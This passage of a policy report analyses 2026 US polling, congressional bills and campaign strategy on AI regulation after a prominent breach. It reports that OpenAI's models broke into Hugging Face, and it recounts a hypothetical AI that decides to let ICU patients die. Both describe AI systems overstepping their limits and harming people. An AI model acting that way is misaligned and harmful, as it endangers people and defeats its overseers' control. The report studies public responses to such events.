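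Resignation may do more damage among legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often treated AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal drew on the same belief when he argued that a pause was unfeasible, although he knew that experts had called for one. His remarks concerned feasibility, so they don't show that he wanted less oversight.

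Researchers have observed resignation about AI, but not the fall in support for oversight that it might cause. The fear-appeal studies give little reason to expect such a fall. They suggest that a frightening clip would persuade more people if it came with a specific rule and a reason to think the rule would work.

### Wanting to win

An impressive AI demonstration can make people want to slow down or speed up. An American who sees a Chinese company's video generator outdo Hollywood may worry about the technology, but also about the United States falling behind. Opponents of AI regulation appeal to the fear of falling behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued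 in an essay against AI safety regulation that China's victory was the greatest risk.

Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 43% thought U.S. leadership was extremely or very important, while 22% thought it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to consider it important, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as people under 30. In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was. A demonstration by a Chinese company would confirm many Americans' suspicion that China is ahead.

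However, when pollsters make people choose between safety rules and faster AI development, a large majority choose the rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 + 79 − 100 = 59, at least 59% must have held both views.

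Gallup's question didn't say which rules the government would keep, and it mentioned slower development without mentioning China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that did mention China. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A majority had also preferred stricter rules when asked a similar question in March 2025. The Seedance clip appeared between the two surveys, so one striking Chinese success didn't eliminate that majority. However, the 2025 survey asked about American companies' competitiveness in general, and the difference in wording may have hidden a smaller change.

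Other surveys have had similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Rachyl Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations, which have their own reasons to want restrictions. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) found that citizens of six countries were much less keen on deregulation than their governments were.

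A slogan about winning gets more support when nobody mentions the tradeoffs. Toscano and Stone showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks about helping American companies win by removing "a lot of red tape". More people agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%). But about 80% of respondents to the same survey wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Many people seem to dislike red tape in general but still want particular rules.

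None of these polls shows how people who want safety rules react to a rival's breakthrough. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a closer test, an American survey experiment in which people read messages about an AI arms race between the two countries. Only one message made a clear difference, and it reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment used short texts, well before systems such as Seedance existed, and studied military investment and cooperation with China, not safety testing. The rivalry effect on support for AI safety rules is therefore still an inference from what politicians and executives say, and the polls provide little evidence for it.

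Rivalry might instead change which rules people want. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that advocates regulation, found Republicans more supportive than Democrats of export controls on AI (72% against 61%) and of national-security testing for the most capable models (65% against 56%). A display of Chinese power could make both forms of oversight more popular. Support for agreements with other countries looks more vulnerable. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while 49%, including six in ten Republicans, wanted it to act independently. A clip that made China look threatening could turn the narrow majority for coordination into a minority without making anyone less willing to regulate AI at home.

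## Does public alarm turn into political pressure, and for which rules?

House members announced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but by early December 2026 the United States still had no federal standard for AI safety. Most voters wanted binding rules, but few of them based their vote on AI, and President Trump opposed regulation. Most people prefer required safeguards to a halt in development, including most of those who fear for human survival.

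### Why a majority can want rules and not get them

Legislators have more reason to care how many constituents would change their vote over a rule than how many agree with it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. A hypothetical district of 100,000 voters divided the same way would have 78,000 supporters of the standards and 8,000 opponents. If 1% of the supporters and 12% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backed the standards would gain 780 votes and lose 960.

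If a frightening clip raised support to 84%, the gain would grow only to 840 votes, which is still too few. If the clip instead doubled the share of supporters who vote based on AI, the gain would be 1,560 votes. The shares of people who would change their vote are invented, but they illustrate why salience can matter more than extra support once most people already agree. Opponents can also spend money, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention several political funds that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI.

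AI looks most pressing when pollsters ask about it alone. In the May poll that Balara describes, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted for Fox News, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, run by a Harvard research centre and two polling firms, also asks voters to compare issues. According to HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*, inflation was still voters' top personal concern (45%) in late September, soon after the resignations and warnings about AI. In November, 23% of midterm voters named inflation and the cost of living as the most important factor in their vote. Democracy and jobs came next with 10% each, so at most about 10% can have named AI. Only 4% named the conflict with Iran, which suggests that even a widely reported war can decide few votes.

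In the July edition of the same poll, Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll (2026), 53% of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured slowing AI development, and 15% said they would be less likely. These answers may overstate how much AI would affect an election, because respondents knew nothing else about the hypothetical candidate, whereas a real one also has a party and a position on prices.

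Voters who want AI rules may also not know which party to reward. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from early 2026, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would handle AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Weak party divisions should make a bipartisan bill easier to pass, but they also mean neither party loses much by doing nothing.

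### Extinction or jobs?

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public demand for AI rules, thinks campaigners have relied too much on talk of extinction. In a November 2025 paper for the foundation, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised the public, and that campaigners should emphasise harms people can picture in their own lives. They cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through public statements by experts and an international safety summit, then rose in late August 2025, when news stories linked teenagers' suicides to chatbots.

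In their message test, each person completed 15 rounds, each time seeing four of 18 messages and picking the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it second to last in some groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

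Respondents who picked a most compelling message also had to pick a least compelling one, so some messages would score badly even if all 18 were persuasive. Respondents also didn't have to sign anything or take any other action, and in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the messages that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

The foundation's focus groups also raise a problem for the strategy it recommends. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may help explain why Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses worried people without changing the policies they wanted.

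Polls from 2026 partly support the foundation. In July, voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll named job losses (41%) and power use (30%) as the main dangers of AI, and opposition had grown fastest to local data centres, which people associate with their electricity bills. But in the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This suggests that fear of losing control of AI had become an ordinary concern by then, but it doesn't show which issue people would fight for, since they could give both the same rating.

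People can be enthusiastic about AI and still become politically active. The foundation used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to identify a group it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites". They use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they also worry acutely about its risks and join protests much more often than average. A product showcase could both reach these people and worry them.

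### How long attention lasts, and who can use it

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in a problem that nobody has solved, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. Specialists know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can fix the problem.
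3. People learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did at the start.

Downs thought the agencies and programmes that governments create in the second stage often survive after the public loses interest. Brief alarm can therefore have lasting effects, as it did with Europe's rules on genetically modified food.

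He expected this cycle when a problem harms only a minority, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI has so far met the first two conditions better than the third. Companies keep releasing striking new systems, which could renew interest before it fades.

In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start such periods of attention. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that these events influence policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups pressed for action, and Congress, which had argued over similar bills for more than a decade,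 passed an oil pollution law the next year. Hurricanes often did more damage but led to less policy debate, because few organised groups were pressing for better preparation.

The Hugging Face breach fits only part of Birkland's definition, because members of Congress responded almost immediately but much of the public apparently didn't hear about it.

### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect a smaller disaster to make rules possible. They think it would teach the public little that is new, but would make known dangers feel real, show worried people that others are worried too, and make a popular but low-priority issue more pressing.

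Some people cite Sputnik as an example of public alarm leading to legislation. Americans vaguely knew about Soviet progress in rockets and nuclear weapons before October 1957, but the satellite shocked them, and within a year Congress had passed a law that spent heavily on science and other education. People who use this example sometimes admit that Sputnik also started a race. A frightening AI event could similarly strengthen those who want to build AI faster than China.

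Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a fantasy that a disaster would easily win public support. She argues that an event persuades people only if they already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly when it happens, and know what to do next.

Elmore imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and others are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all. ChatGPT was a warning to Elmore, but she says this was because she already had firm ideas about what a talking machine would imply. She concludes that campaigners have to teach people how to interpret a disaster before it happens.

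Some readers of her argument replied that campaigners should still plan for sudden opportunities, for example by having proposals ready and getting to know officials. Others doubt that anyone needs to die before politicians act. They think less harmful incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, can attract enough attention, and that politicians will act once they realise AI could kill them too.

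Nearly everyone in this dispute favours preparation, so they disagree more about who has to be prepared. If Elmore is right, a large part of the public must be ready to understand an event. Birkland's findings suggest that a few organised groups with a draft law may be enough, at least to get legislators to discuss the issue.

### What Congress did after July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21. On July 23, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. Its sponsors had probably written some of the text before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to draft a bill.

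Senators became more active in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes a safety bill that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune. People who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. A researcher's warning thus seems to have influenced these senators more than the breach did, though the breach may have made the warning easier to believe. On September 15, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

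None of this led to a law before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone. McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but expected the process to be slow.

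The Democrats' victories in November improved the prospects for regulation, but a presidential veto remains the main obstacle. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules but that any bill would have to survive a veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators.

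Legislators were still interested in December, when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the states to keep their patchwork of laws. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI.

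These months give some support to both sides of the warning-shot dispute. An incident that killed nobody, and that much of the public had probably not heard of, quickly led to a bill, which we would not expect from Elmore's account because it is about persuading the public. But proposing a bill takes far less support than passing a law over a president's objections, and Congress had many AI bills before it in 2023 without any incident of this kind. Elmore could reasonably argue that a public prepared to understand the breach would have put more pressure on the people who blocked action.

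### The rules people choose

The AI Policy Institute asked about different rules in different ways and often made people choose between a rule and an alternative. The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Alternative offered | For the rule | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | None (agree or disagree) | 86% | 6% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
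| Mandatory safety testing before release | None (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | None (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |

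When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters preferred the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaign could truthfully cite the first figure and a company the second. The effect was smaller for local data centres, where 57% preferred a ban if the alternative was a data centre with no rules for AI, and 38% did if it came with safety rules and help for workers. Much of the support for bans seems to come from people who object to having no rules.

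The institute advocates regulation, and some of its wording favoured the rules. It described the standards as preventing bioweapons and the loss of human control, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. People can also easily agree that powerful AI should have an off switch when the question doesn't explain what that means. It could mean controlling the chips that AI runs on, cutting off customers' access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre, and these would have very different downsides.

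Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI also find majorities for oversight, but the level of support depends on the question's wording. In the September Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, while 58% said there should be more AI regulations. A specific measure drew more support than regulation in general, as it had among the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

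Support for a pause depends on whether it means slowing down or stopping. In July's Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% of voters said the United States should slow AI development until stronger safeguards exist. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of adults chose stopping and 47% chose slowing down. That 30% is much closer to the 21% who preferred a ban to standards than to the 63% who preferred a ban to nothing.

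There is less evidence on public support for incident reporting, even though the breach made it an obvious subject for a law. The Engagious focus groups accepted mandatory reporting along with five other policies, but focus groups can't show how many Americans would. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, about 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported protecting AI company employees who report wrongdoing. That protection would help regulators learn about incidents that companies prefer not to disclose, but it wouldn't require companies to report them.

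### Do more frightened people want stricter rules?

Most people who worry about human survival don't want a halt. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, but only 30% wanted a halt. Even if everyone who wanted a halt was also concerned, 59% of the concerned group (43 of the 73 points) chose something milder or had no opinion. By the same calculation, so did at least a fifth of the 38% who were very concerned.

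Bullock and colleagues found that people who perceived more risk from AI were considerably more supportive of bans, but they asked about each ban without offering a milder rule as an alternative. Someone frightened of AI might support any restriction a pollster proposes, yet prefer mandatory testing to a ban if offered both.

More worried groups of voters sometimes, but not always, support stricter rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, but 72% of each party supported mandatory testing before release. Among people aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited and 50% preferred required government review to voluntary review, compared with 56% and 65% of all voters. Young people's lower concern may not explain their weaker support for required review, because they differ from older people in many other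 ways, including how much they use AI.

Alarming news doesn't seem to have increased voters' support for slowing AI development much over the summer of 2026. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 67% wanted to slow "the rush on AI" on July 11 and 12, before OpenAI's disclosure. In late September, after the disclosure and the resignation from Anthropic, 66% supported slowing development to account for possible risks. The wording changed, and the margin of error for the comparison is at least three points, so the polls could have missed a small rise, though they would probably have shown a large one.

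The Quinnipiac poll could answer this more directly without another survey, because the same respondents reported how worried they were about human survival and how fast they wanted AI to develop. If very concerned respondents chose to stop development much more often than somewhat concerned ones, fear would at least be associated with wanting stricter limits. If both groups mostly chose to slow down, and the very concerned were more likely to call guardrails "very important", fear would seem to make people feel more strongly about much the same rules.
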